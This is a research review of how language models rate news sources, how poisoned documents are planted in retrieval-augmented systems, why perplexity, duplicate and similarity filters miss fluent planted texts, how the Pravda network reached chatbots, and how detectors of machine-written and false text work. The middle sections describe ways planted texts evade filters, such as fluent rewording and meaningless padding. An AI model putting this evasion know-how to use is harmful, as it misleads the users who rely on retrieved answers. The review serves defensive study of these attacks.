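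The models did surprisingly well with only a web address. Gemini 1.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.78 with the address alone and 0.86 with the homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79.

A smaller experiment compared a model with people. Fifty Italians without training in fact-checking and a set of agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash each chose and ranked five of six criteria, looked at an outlet's homepage and up to two articles, and gave a verdict. Both groups ranked factual accuracy first. The model usually ranked ownership transparency in its top three, while people more often favoured professional writing and the absence of manipulative language. On the 27 outlets that both groups assessed, the people's verdicts had no meaningful relation to NewsGuard's. The model identified all the unreliable outlets but again rejected many reliable ones.

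From these results, Loru and colleagues infer that models approximate judgement with word associations and statistical patterns. They call the outcome epistemia, "the illusion of knowledge emerging when surface plausibility replaces verification". Their evidence includes keywords that the models gave to explain their ratings, such as "conspiracy" for unreliable outlets and words about neutrality and transparency for reliable ones. But a model's explanation may not reveal what produced its rating, and the study doesn't measure the likelihood that the models assign to any page.

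The results with web addresses don't fit the description well. A model that can rate an outlet without seeing its homepage isn't relying on how plausible the page sounds. It has probably learned the outlet's reputation, although some addresses may also contain revealing words. Relying on reputation is different from mistaking fluent text for true text, though it doesn't verify what the outlet says. In the comparison with people, the people gave more weight to the quality of the writing than the models did.

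Walter Quattrociocchi, who co-wrote the study, has made stronger claims elsewhere. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models follow patterns in text and "do not track truth conditions or causal structure", and that making them larger doesn't change this. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, he writes that a model can't represent truth at all. The ratings of news outlets can't establish that last claim, and the truth signal that Marks and Tegmark's probes found in simple statements is evidence against it. Models may still not use such a signal when they rate a source.

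The article also describes epistemia as a mistake people make when they take a model's fluent answer for a true one. This version is easier to defend because it fits the research on processing fluency and doesn't depend on what happens inside the model.

In the models' defence, they do pay attention to sources, as Schuster and colleagues' experiments show. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) also cites work by Khan and colleagues in which models systematically preferred some named sources over others. Agreement with expert ratings is also useful whatever produces it. Most people who trust an encyclopedia have never checked how its editors work, and relying on a deserved reputation can be reasonable by Goldman's standard of a reliable process. By that standard, the models did better than the untrained people, at least at recognising unreliable outlets.

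The reply is strongest for well-known outlets in a sample like this one. A new site has no reputation to recall, and an old reputation may be out of date. The usefulness of a rating also depends on how common unreliable outlets are, and they made up 48% of Loru and colleagues' sample. Suppose a model catches 95% of unreliable outlets and wrongly flags 35% of reliable ones. If half of all outlets are unreliable, 73% of those it flags will be unreliable, but that share falls to 23% if only a tenth of all outlets are.

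A model may also rate a source correctly without that rating affecting its answer. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* credits Ashkinaze and colleagues with distinguishing misjudging a source's reliability from failing to use a correct estimate of it. Schuster and colleagues' results suggest how the second failure might happen. When they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually favoured the same source as in their answers, and more strongly. Yet showing a social media user's table twice was enough to make the models choose it over the government's.

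## Perplexity filters against planted documents

Many RAG systems search collections that outsiders can add to, such as the open web or a wiki. Anyone who wants a model to give a particular answer can plant a document that supports that answer for the retriever to find. A common defence is to screen the retrieved documents before the language model reads them. Perplexity is an attractive test because it needs no trusted evidence or examples of earlier attacks, but it mainly catches badly written text.

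### How the filter works

The filter scores each retrieved document with a language model, often GPT-2, and drops those whose perplexity is above a threshold. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) state the assumption behind this in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, writing that a lower score indicates "a greater likelihood of the text being benign". Their score is the logarithm of the perplexity, which ranks documents in the same order.

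The threshold is usually set using clean documents. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, chose theirs so that 99% of a sample of clean documents scored below it. This keeps almost all clean documents, but the filter then catches a planted document only if it is less predictable than almost everything else the retriever finds. Lowering the threshold catches more planted documents but also removes more clean ones.

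### Garbled and fluent documents

The filter works well on gibberish. A 2024 study tested it on texts that make a RAG system refuse to answer. A search procedure had picked many of their words for their effect on the system rather than for their meaning. Under Llama 2 7B, the average perplexity was 290.64 for about 680 of these texts and 15.93 for 250 clean documents. The study reports an AUC of 0.05, which is 0.95 with the order reversed, so the planted text had the higher perplexity in about 95% of random pairs of one planted text and one clean document.

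Fluent text is much harder to catch. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, had GPT-4 write false texts and found that a threshold low enough to catch most of them also flagged a large share of the clean ones. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GraphRAG under Fire*, studied a kind of RAG that first turns its documents into a network of linked facts. Perplexity filtering had an AUC of 0.53 for planted texts written by GPT-4o, barely better than guessing. The AUC was 0.68 for texts written by a Llama model, but catching 80% of them meant flagging 60% of the clean texts. At those rates, a filter applied to 10,000 documents, 200 of them planted, would flag 160 planted documents and 5,880 clean ones.

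Both papers name cl100k_base as the model that computed the perplexities. But cl100k_base is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear what produced the scores.

Kumar and Sahaym repeated the test with GPT-2, using PoisonedRAG's own texts for general questions and texts they generated from its published template for three specialist collections:

| Collection | Planted texts missed | Clean texts removed | Planted texts missed if the filter may remove 5% of clean texts |
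| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General questions | 100% | 0.5% | 80.9% |
| Medical | 6.2% | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Financial | 100% | 0.5% | 100% |
| Legal | 55.1% | 0.0% | 39.2% |

The AUC for the general questions was 0.773, so perplexity carried some information about which texts were planted, but none of the planted texts crossed a threshold that spares clean documents.

Kumar and Sahaym attribute the good medical result to the way they generated the texts. Length may be part of the reason, because the planted medical texts were shorter than the clean ones and short texts tend to have higher perplexity. In the financial collection, the planted texts were usually longer, and the filter caught none of them.

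Planted text can even be more predictable than clean text. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested texts that make a model's answers vague and noncommittal rather than false. They measured perplexity with Llama 2 7B on three sets of questions. An AUC below 0.5 means that the planted texts were usually the more predictable ones:

| Questions | Average perplexity, planted | Average perplexity, clean | AUC |
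| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General (NQ) | 12.2 | 29.0 | 0.548 |
| Needing several facts (HotpotQA) | 13.1 | 13.3 | 0.760 |
| Financial (FiQA) | 11.4 | 20.1 | 0.197 |

On the financial questions, the planted text was more predictable in about 80% of pairs, so a perplexity filter would favour it. Rejecting predictable documents instead wouldn't help much, because that would also remove the best-written clean documents.

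On the general questions, the clean documents had more than twice the average perplexity of the planted ones, yet the AUC was close to 0.5. A few clean documents with extremely high perplexity had pulled up the average (the standard deviation was 101.1, compared with 2.1 for the planted texts). A threshold of 30, for example, would remove some of those clean documents and hardly any planted ones.

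*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of RAG security, similarly concludes that well-disguised planted texts make perplexity-based cleaning "largely ineffective". Filtering out gibberish still helps because it forces attackers to write readable text, but language models have made that easy.

### Comparing the two halves of a document

Cheng and colleagues also found that scoring whole documents worked badly. On the general questions, the ordinary filter removed 59.3% of PoisonedRAG's texts and 69.7% of the clean ones. Without an attack, it removed only about 20% of clean texts. Cheng and colleagues don't explain why it removed more of them during an attack.

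Their alternative, called RAGuard, splits each document in two and removes it in any of three cases:

- The two halves differ unusually in log perplexity.
- Either half has an unusually high perplexity.
- The document as a whole is unusually similar to the user's question.

On the general questions, RAGuard missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's texts and removed 2.8% of clean ones. Without the similarity test, it missed 10.7% on those questions and about 30% to 35% on two other sets.

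Much of this success may come from PoisonedRAG's code putting the target question, word for word, at the start of each planted text. Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question and changed nothing else. The retriever still found 93% of the texts, but the share that their version of RAGuard missed rose from 19.1% to 76.3%. Cheng and colleagues had tested planted texts reworded by GPT-4 or human writers, and RAGuard missed less than 5% of those on the same questions. Some of the disagreement may be due to the two papers using different retrievers and to Kumar and Sahaym writing their own implementation. But the test without the question is more realistic, because a false web page doesn't have to contain a user's exact question.

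Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences and found that 12 gave no false-alarm rate for the threshold the defence used. Without that rate, a low miss rate means little, because a filter could achieve it by removing every document. A classifier with a high AUC can also have a useless threshold. After Kumar and Sahaym lengthened the planted medical texts with meaningless filler, their own classifier still had an AUC of 0.953 but missed 98.6% of those texts at its usual threshold. A new threshold that removed 5% of clean texts would have reduced the miss rate to 32.1%, but an operator can make that change only after noticing the attack.

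### Why fluency can count against a text

Bayes' theorem shows how the filter can go from useful to harmful without any change in the filter itself. In the earlier example of an honest setting, half of all texts were true, and 60% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones were fluent. A fluent text was then true with a probability of 0.67. Suppose that people who write falsehoods now polish them until 90% are fluent:

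P(true | fluent) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40

Out of 100 true and 100 false texts, a filter that keeps only fluent ones keeps 60 true and 90 false. It discards 40 true and 10 false, so 80% of the discarded texts are true. A reader would do better without the filter, because only 40% of the kept texts are true, compared with 50% of the original set.

The result holds even if the share of true texts isn't half, because learning that a text is fluent always multiplies the odds that it is true by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. If 90% of the texts in a collection are true, a fluent one has only an 86% chance of being true. The filter stops being useful when false texts are fluent as often as true ones, and any further improvement in the writing of false texts makes the filter worse.

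The share of true texts in the whole collection can also mislead. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, planted texts made up only about 2% of each collection but between 9% and 75% of the documents retrieved for the targeted questions, depending on the collection and the attack. An operator who checked a random sample, as the method of Pham Van and Tran seems to require, would find the collection very reliable and be badly wrong about the targeted questions.

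### Borrowed familiarity

A perplexity filter is poorly suited to catching false documents that are familiar to the model, whether through their style, their claim or repetition across many sites.

A standard style is the easiest to imitate because current language models write it by default, and it may also raise the document's rank in a retriever's results. Kumar and Sahaym found that ordinary prose around a planted claim could determine the score almost by itself.

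A planted document can also repeat a common misconception, so that even the disputed words are predictable. The model that writes the answer may have learned the same misconception, in which case its own knowledge won't help it reject the document. That knowledge gives weak protection in any case. When Liang and colleagues let the model use it alongside the documents, the share of successful attacks fell by only 0.9 to 5.8 percentage points. Their falsehoods weren't popular misconceptions, against which a model's knowledge would presumably help even less.

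Repetition puts the same claim on many pages that seem to have different authors. More of the retrieved documents then support the claim, and models tend to give weight to repeated claims even when the copies have one source. Deleting duplicates works only if the copies have nearly the same wording. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a duplicate filter missed 67.8% of PoisonedRAG's texts, and 98.9% once the shared question at the start was removed.

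### The Pravda network

The best-known case of large-scale repetition is a group of pro-Russian websites called the Pravda network. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed over 190 of these sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes how one developer prepared its training data. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. It writes little itself. Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* describes it as republishing state media, influencers and officials through "seemingly independent websites". The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the network was aimed at language models rather than people, and called the tactic LLM grooming.

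In *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) tested whether it worked by auditing ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. According to a copy of the full report in the AI Incident Database, the auditors put 15 false narratives that the network had spread to each chatbot in three ways: as an innocent question, as a leading question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone trying to spread it. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the falsehood, 48.22% debunked it and 18.22% did neither.

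The average depends on the share of prompts that are hostile. The German broadcaster DW later reported, from the researchers' unpublished figures, that neutral or biased prompts drew a wrong answer about 16% of the time. These figures may not come from the same audit. If they do, the hostile third of the prompts must have drawn one about 69% of the time for the average to be 33.55%.

*LLMs grooming or data voids* disputes the grooming explanation and argues that chatbots cite the network mainly when nobody else has covered a subject, which researchers call a data void. On one day in April 2025, the researchers put 13 prompts to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2, using four separate instances of each chatbot in each of two countries, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and 34 (8%) linked to a Pravda site. Four of those 34 used the link to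 support the false claim. Most of the rest warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but about a third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports".

The links were not spread evenly over the prompts:

| Type of prompt | Prompts | Answers | Answers with a Pravda link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taken from NewsGuard's audit | 5 | 160 | 14 |
| Broad claims that major media had debunked | 3 | 96 | 0 |
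| Very specific claims found in Pravda stories | 5 | 160 | 20 |

If the network had influenced chatbots in general, some answers about the broad claims would probably have linked to it too. None did, which suggests that better sources outranked the network wherever they existed.

The study's 416 answers come from only 13 prompts, though, so a few different questions could have changed the rates considerably. Links also show only what a chatbot found by searching. A model could repeat a false claim it had absorbed in training without linking to anything, and neither audit separates claims learned in training from those found by searching. The low rate of false answers is some evidence against a strong effect from training, at least for these claims.

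The two explanations are also more compatible than the titles suggest. A network that publishes millions of articles will cover many subjects that reputable outlets ignore, and the data-void study acknowledges that somebody may create such gaps deliberately. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to the network on Wikipedia, a more reputable source through which they could reach models. The practical disagreement is about how often an ordinary user would encounter the problem. The data-void study has the better argument on this point, because the user has to ask a very specific question about a neglected subject and the chatbot then has to treat what it finds as reliable.

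Later audits support the idea that the results depend largely on the choice of questions. Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71%. "Contested or false" is a broader category than the other audits used. The think tank Demos analysed 3,000 answers from five models about claims by one Russian outlet under EU sanctions. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported the claims, 31% used them without mentioning their origin, and 52% refuted them.

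Chatbots do better on falsehoods that have received news coverage. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than the search engines, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The balance of coverage in a language also seems to matter. NewsGuard found that chatbots spread pro-China falsehoods in 33% of answers in Mandarin, where state content dominates the media, and 24% in English.

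None of these audits measured perplexity, so they can't show whether predictable wording helped the network. They do suggest that a perplexity filter would be the wrong remedy. Articles copied from state media are mostly ordinary journalistic prose, and on a neglected subject a filter has few or no clean documents to keep instead.

### Agreement between documents

Another method, RobustRAG, compares documents by having the model answer the question separately from each retrieved document and then taking a vote on the final answer. Cheng and colleagues tested it against PoisonedRAG's texts on three sets of questions. The model answered none of the targeted questions correctly without a defence, and 53% to 63% of them with the vote. The method requires an extra answer for every document, and it can't be expected to work once most of the retrieved documents are planted.

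Kumar and Sahaym compared several filters on the same retrieved documents. These are the results for PoisonedRAG's texts without the copied question, with average times per query on a desktop computer's processor:

| Filter | What it looks for | Planted texts missed | Clean texts removed | Seconds per query |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | Unpredictable text | 100% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
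| RAGuard | Uneven text, or text too similar to the question | 76.3% | 6.1% | 0.49 |
| Duplicate filter | Copies and near-copies | 98.9% | 0.9% | 0.0004 |
| TrustRAG, first stage | Groups of very similar texts | 7.0% | 15.3% | 0.13 |
| Contradiction check | Documents that conflict with the rest | 86.6% | 38.8% | 7.26 |

The contradiction check was the slowest by far and removed many more clean documents than planted ones. It keeps the largest set of documents in which no two contradict each other. Planted texts for the same question all support the same answer, so they probably often formed that set.

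TrustRAG relies on the opposite assumption, that close similarity between documents is suspicious. This worked well here, but it can also remove many clean documents. On the financial collection it removed 66.5% of them. Cheng and colleagues found that it removed 55.2% of clean texts on the general questions, and the model then answered only 56.2% of the targeted questions correctly. TrustRAG also went from missing none of the planted medical texts to missing 82.7% after they were padded with meaningless filler.

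The contradiction check and TrustRAG treat the same evidence in opposite ways because agreement is ambiguous. Five similar pages may come from five people who checked a fact or from one person who published it five times. Agreement counts as corroboration only if the sources are independent, and the wording of the pages is often not enough to tell whether they are.

A simpler defense is to retrieve more documents, so that good sources outnumber planted ones. Zou and colleagues raised the number from 5 to 50, of which only about 10% were planted. On one set of questions, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time, down from 99%. The model also has to read ten times as much text for every question.

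### Provenance and source ratings

Provenance, the record of where a document came from, supplies information that the text doesn't contain. Liang and colleagues tried a simple version. They added a one-sentence trustworthiness rating to every text, giving clean texts five out of five and questionable ones three out of five. On one dataset, the share of successful attacks fell from 89.2% to 45.7%, a far larger improvement than they got from rewording the question or letting the model use its own knowledge. The ratings required no change to the model.

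However, the researchers knew which texts they had planted, so the labels were always right. This makes the result closer to an upper limit for the method than to a forecast, and even with perfect labels the attack succeeded nearly half the time. A stronger system could use the ratings to rank or exclude documents instead of leaving the model to interpret them, but Liang and colleagues note that this would mean rebuilding much of the software. Kumar and Sahaym have a similar reservation about their own data. The source's name alone identified every planted text, so they do not count any result from source trust as a success in detection.

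Real ratings contain errors. When Loru and colleagues asked models to rate news outlets, some models misjudged about a third of the reliable ones. Human raters should do better, but they cost more and can't cover every site. Their ratings are most useful against outlets already known to be unreliable. NewsGuard gives the Pravda network 7.5 points out of 100, so a system that consulted the rating would have little reason to trust its articles, however well written.

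Some developers exclude such sites. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing domains that appear on disinformation blacklists or fall under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, before training. The Global Disinformation Index suggests, as an untested hypothesis, a regularly updated exclusion list for the sites that chatbots search. Checking an address against a list takes almost no time. It is harder to decide which sources belong on the list and to keep it current, since an operator with nearly 200 sites can easily open another.

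An exclusion list also can't supply the missing coverage. If the only pages on a subject come from excluded sites, the retriever will return nothing relevant, and the model has to say it found no reliable source or fall back on what it learned in training. The data-void study therefore recommends that search engines warn users about such gaps and work with reputable news organisations to fill them.

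## Detectors of machine-written text and false news

A perplexity filter in a RAG system discards documents that are too unpredictable, whereas detectors of machine-written text flag predictable text as possibly machine-written. The filter can therefore accept a polished paragraph as reliable even though a detector would flag it, and neither checks whether the paragraph is true.

### How predictability reveals a machine

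The simplest detector computes the average log likelihood of a text under some language model. According to *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), a high value indicates machine-written text and a low one suggests a human writer. The method works because language models mostly generate words that are probable under themselves and similar models, while people use improbable words more often. It fails when a person writes predictably or a machine writes about an unusual subject.

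DetectGPT, from 2023, measures whether small changes make a text less probable:

d(x) = log P(x) − average of log P(x′)

Here x is the passage and each x′ is a slightly altered copy. Nearly any change to a machine's text replaces a probable word with a less probable one, so d is large. Changes to a person's text lower its probability less consistently, so d is closer to zero. *SPADE* (2026) describes machine-written text as sitting at a local maximum of probability. A successor, Fast-DetectGPT, saves time by replacing the altered copies with a calculation from a model's token probabilities.

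Binoculars, from 2024, deals with odd topics. An unusual request can make a model write text with high perplexity, which a plain perplexity test then attributes to a person. *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026) explains that the developers of Binoculars called this the "Capybara Problem". Their solution uses two closely related models:

score = log PPL / log X-PPL

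PPL is the text's perplexity. X-PPL, the cross-perplexity, measures how surprising one model finds the other model's predictions at the same points in the text. A low score points to a machine. Suppose a machine-written paragraph about the weather has a log perplexity of 2.0 and a log cross-perplexity of 2.5, for a score of 0.8. A machine-written paragraph about a capybara that runs a bank might have 4.0 and 5.0. Its perplexity is about seven times as high, but its score is again 0.8. If a person wrote about the same capybara with a log perplexity of 5.0, the score would be 1.0. (These numbers are invented.)

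### How well detectors recognise recent models

*Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* reports that Binoculars has an accuracy above 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.01% on stories, news and student essays. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026) presents a detector that shuffles a text and measures how its perplexity changes, since shuffling affects machine-written text more. On RAID, a large public benchmark, this detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of human texts, compared with 0.5% for Binoculars and 1.7% for Fast-DetectGPT. The false-positive rate for Binoculars on RAID is 50 times the rate in the first paper, so an error rate measured on one collection of texts is a poor guide to the rate on another.

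Results also depend on which model wrote the text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) cites a test in which Binoculars had an AUC of at least 0.88 for several models but only 0.55 for Claude, which is close to guessing. In *DetectRL-X* (2026), Binoculars clearly outperformed Fast-DetectGPT on text from DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Qwen-Max. Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, found that such detectors depend heavily on the model that computes the probabilities. Detectors trained on labelled examples did very well on material like their training data but much worse on other material. The commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram are trained classifiers.

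Another approach is simply to ask a general-purpose language model who wrote a text. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts*, did this with 15 models released between 2023 and 2026. Each model wrote 1,000 short texts, then judged its own, those of the other 14 models, and 1,000 by people. The researchers collected more than 233,000 usable verdicts:

| Release of the judging model | Average F1 | Human texts wrongly flagged | Texts by 2026 models missed |
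| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 to early 2024 | 22.8% | 13.0% | 81.9% |
| 2024–25 | 52.5% | 36.5% | 48.1% |
| 2026 | 93.1% | 3.6% | 13.4% |

The newest models are much better at detecting machine-written text, although text from the newest models is the hardest for them to recognise. The results may somewhat overstate their accuracy, because the human texts come from a public benchmark that the 2026 models could have seen in training, and nobody tried to disguise the machine-written texts.

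Even these error rates can produce many false accusations. If 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written, a detector with the 2026 averages will catch about 87 of them and wrongly flag about 32 of the 900 written by people. People will therefore have written about 27% of the flagged essays.

The verdicts don't seem to depend mainly on how predictable a text is to the model judging it. If they did, each model should recognise its own text best, but none of the 15 did. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average F1, at 99.2%, but scored only 93.9% on its own text. Four models were significantly better at recognising their own text than text from other models of the same generation, and three were significantly worse. In their explanations, the models often gave regular structure and generic wording as signs of a machine and specific detail as a sign of a person. Yuan and colleagues warn that such explanations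 may not show how the models reached their verdicts.

### Writers whose prose is predictable

People who write in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary and more standard phrases, which makes their prose predictable. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023) that detectors wrongly flagged such writers' work as machine-written much more often than that of native speakers. The detectors make this mistake because they treat predictable text as machine-written.

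Binoculars should in principle reduce the problem, because if simple vocabulary makes a text easier for both of the detector's models to predict, perplexity and cross-perplexity both fall and the score may change little. But better averages don't show that the problem has gone away. Yuan and colleagues' rate of 3.6% covers all the human texts together. If non-native speakers wrote a tenth of them, detectors could flag 27% of their work and 1% of everyone else's and still average 3.6%.

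### Machine-written is not the same as false

People and machines can both write true and false text, which gives four combinations. A detector of machine-written text separates them by author, while a fact-checker needs to separate them by truth. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, found that false-news detectors can confuse the two. They trained ten detectors, all based on small language models such as BERT, on celebrity news from a collection called GossipCop, to which they had added false articles by ChatGPT. They then tested the detectors on all four combinations, using ChatGPT's paraphrases of real articles as the true machine-written news. These are the shares that RoBERTa-Large, one of the ten, classified correctly:

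| Writer | True articles | False articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 80.9% | 78.0% |
| Machine | 24.2% | 99.9% |

RoBERTa-Large called about three-quarters of the true machine-written articles false. The other nine detectors got between 31% and 58% of these articles right.

This is largely due to the training data, which contained true and false articles by people but only false ones by ChatGPT. Machine authorship was therefore perfect evidence of falsehood during training. When Su and colleagues added true articles paraphrased by ChatGPT, RoBERTa-Large's accuracy on such articles rose to 90.7%. Its accuracy on false articles by people also rose, to 84.5%, perhaps because it could no longer rely on authorship.

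*A Survey on Automatic Credibility Assessment of Textual Credibility Signals* (Srba, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues, 2024) lists machine authorship among the typical credibility signals. It can be useful where machine-written texts are false more often than human ones, as on a website that publishes fabricated stories in bulk. But it becomes less reliable when honest writers use language models to edit accurate reports.

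### False-news detectors that learn style

A text's style can carry some information about its truth. Srba and colleagues describe research by Grieve and Woodfield on Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter who invented parts of his stories. His false articles contained less information and sounded less confident than his real ones. But style is a weaker guide across many writers than within one reporter's work. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) cites a 2018 study by Potthast and colleagues in which style separated extremely partisan articles from mainstream ones fairly well (F1 of 0.78) but separated false news from true news poorly (F1 of 0.46).

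Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, tested how much 13 detectors relied on style. They had a language model rewrite the true test articles in the style of a tabloid and the false ones in the style of reputable journalism, while keeping the content. Macro-F1 fell for every detector on all three collections of news, by 2.6 to 38.3 points. RoBERTa's score fell from 74.1% to 71.0% on GossipCop, but from 82.1% to 52.5% on a collection of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, where style was probably a stronger clue to whether a story was true.

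Their remedy, SheepDog, trains on each article together with one copy in a reliable style and one in an unreliable style. Part of what it minimises during training is

style loss = ½ × [D(reliable-style copy; original) + D(unreliable-style copy; original)]

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the detector's predictions for the two versions, so training penalizes the detector whenever a change of style changes its prediction. Schuster and colleagues used the same idea to make a model ignore repeated tables. In the satire collection, SheepDog scored 93.0% on the original articles and 85.6% on the restyled ones, compared with RoBERTa's 52.5% on the restyled ones. Without the restyled training copies, SheepDog's score on the restyled test articles fell to 53.3%. GPT-3.5 wrote both the training copies and the restyled test articles, so SheepDog might do worse on articles restyled by another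 model.

### Harder or easier to catch

In *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?*, Chen and Shu (2023) compared false political news written by people with ChatGPT's versions of the same stories. Ten untrained people recognised 40.7% of the original stories as false, but only 24.2% of the versions that ChatGPT had rewritten to be more convincing. Plain paraphrasing made little difference (38.4%). GPT-4 recognised 48.6% of the originals and 34.8% of the rewritten versions. When it reasoned before answering, it recognised 62.6% and 53.6%.

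These results seem to contradict those of Su and colleagues, whose detectors caught nearly all machine-written falsehoods. But Su and colleagues had trained their detectors on many of ChatGPT's false articles, while Chen and Shu tested people and models without such training. Machine style helps a detector that has learned to associate it with falsehood, but it can make readers who haven't learned that association less suspicious.

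All the articles that people judged in Chen and Shu's experiment were false, so someone who called everything false would have scored 100%. The drop from 40.7% to 24.2% shows that people trusted the rewritten stories more, but it doesn't show that they became worse at telling true from false, because they might also have trusted true stories more if those had been rewritten.

### What newer tests add

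In *Truth over Tricks*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest evidence that false-news detectors can learn to rely on perplexity. They selected training articles in which perplexity was linked to truth, then reversed the link in the test articles. On GossipCop, a detector based on the language model DeBERTa was 25.6% accurate, compared with 79.1% after training on a random selection of the same size. On factual claims made from quiz-style questions and answers, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 26.0%. Accuracy this far below 50% means that the detector had learned the link and kept applying it after the reversal.

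The effect varied between collections. Accuracy rose slightly on another set of celebrity news, from 79.2% to 83.3%, and hardly changed on some others. Wan and colleagues also created the link between perplexity and truth deliberately. In an ordinary collection of social media rumours, true and false items had similar perplexities, so a detector could have learned little from them. The danger is greatest when a detector's training data happen to contain such a link, for example because one language model wrote all the false articles.

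Detectors that rely on a prompt instead of training were less sensitive to style. In a similar test with articles that a language model had rewritten, DeBERTa's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 80.2% to 11.2%, while Llama 3's fell only from 58.8% to 54.8%. However, guessing would give about 50% if true and false items were equally common, so Llama 3 was not far above chance even before the rewriting.

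Lai tested four newer models on true articles from GossipCop and found a different kind of error. Two of the models wrongly called entertainment news fake more often than hard news, DeepSeek-V3.2 by 10.1 percentage points and GPT-5.2 by 8.8. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash showed no comparable difference. When Lai rewrote entertainment articles in the style of hard news, the verdicts changed only slightly and inconsistently, so style can't explain most of the gap.

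In a sample of the wrong verdicts, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify or entertainment journalism as inferior. Asking DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as an entertainment fact-checker roughly halved its false alarms, with no detectable drop in the number of fake articles it caught. The same prompt hardly helped GPT-5.2. A newer model may therefore be less easily misled by polished wording but still judge an article by its genre. The models also had only the articles' text to go on, so some doubt about unsourced gossip was reasonable.

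### Asking about evidence and sourcing

Journalists and fact-checkers usually look at several features of an article, such as whether it gives evidence and whom it cites. Srba and colleagues call these features credibility signals and describe a method that detects them and then combines them into a score. Readers can also use the individual signals, as they would a food label.

Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues (2023), in *Weakly Supervised Veracity Classification with LLM-Predicted Credibility Signals*, built a system of this kind called Pastel, which appeared in a journal in 2025. It works as follows:

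1. A version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters reads an article's title and text and answers a question about one signal with "yes", "no" or "unsure". It repeats this separately for each of 19 signals.
2. Each signal describes a weakness. Examples are a lack of evidence, no cited experts or documents, a misleading headline, sensational language, spelling mistakes, and a story that no reputable outlet has reported.
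3. A statistical model gives each signal a weight and combines the answers into a verdict.

A simple majority vote would count a weak signal as much as a strong one, and would count nearly the same signal twice if two questions overlapped. Pastel instead estimates weights from articles without true or false labels, using the model

P(Λ, Y) = (1/Z) × exp[Σ w · φ(Λᵢ, yᵢ)]

Λᵢ is the set of answers for article i, yᵢ is its unknown label, and φ records features such as which questions received an answer and which answers agree. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights w to maximize the probability of the observed answers, summed over every possible set of labels.

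The method does not require labelling, but it depends on patterns of agreement among the signals. If several of them respond to sloppy writing, they will agree whether or not sloppy articles are false.

Leite and colleagues compared Pastel with asking the same Llama 2 model directly whether an article contained misinformation, and with a RoBERTa classifier trained on labelled articles. The table gives macro-F1, where 1 is perfect:

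| Collection | Direct question | Pastel | RoBERTa trained on the same collection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PolitiFact (politics) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| GossipCop (celebrities) | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| FakeNewsAMT (mostly politics) | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Celebrity (celebrities) | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.89 |

Pastel did much better than the direct question but worse than RoBERTa, which had the advantage of labelled examples from the same collection. When the researchers trained on one collection and tested on another, Pastel did better, averaging 0.75 to RoBERTa's 0.46. A RoBERTa classifier trained on PolitiFact scored only 0.25 on GossipCop. RoBERTa had evidently learned features of a particular collection, possibly including its style and subjects, while questions about evidence and sourcing apply more widely.

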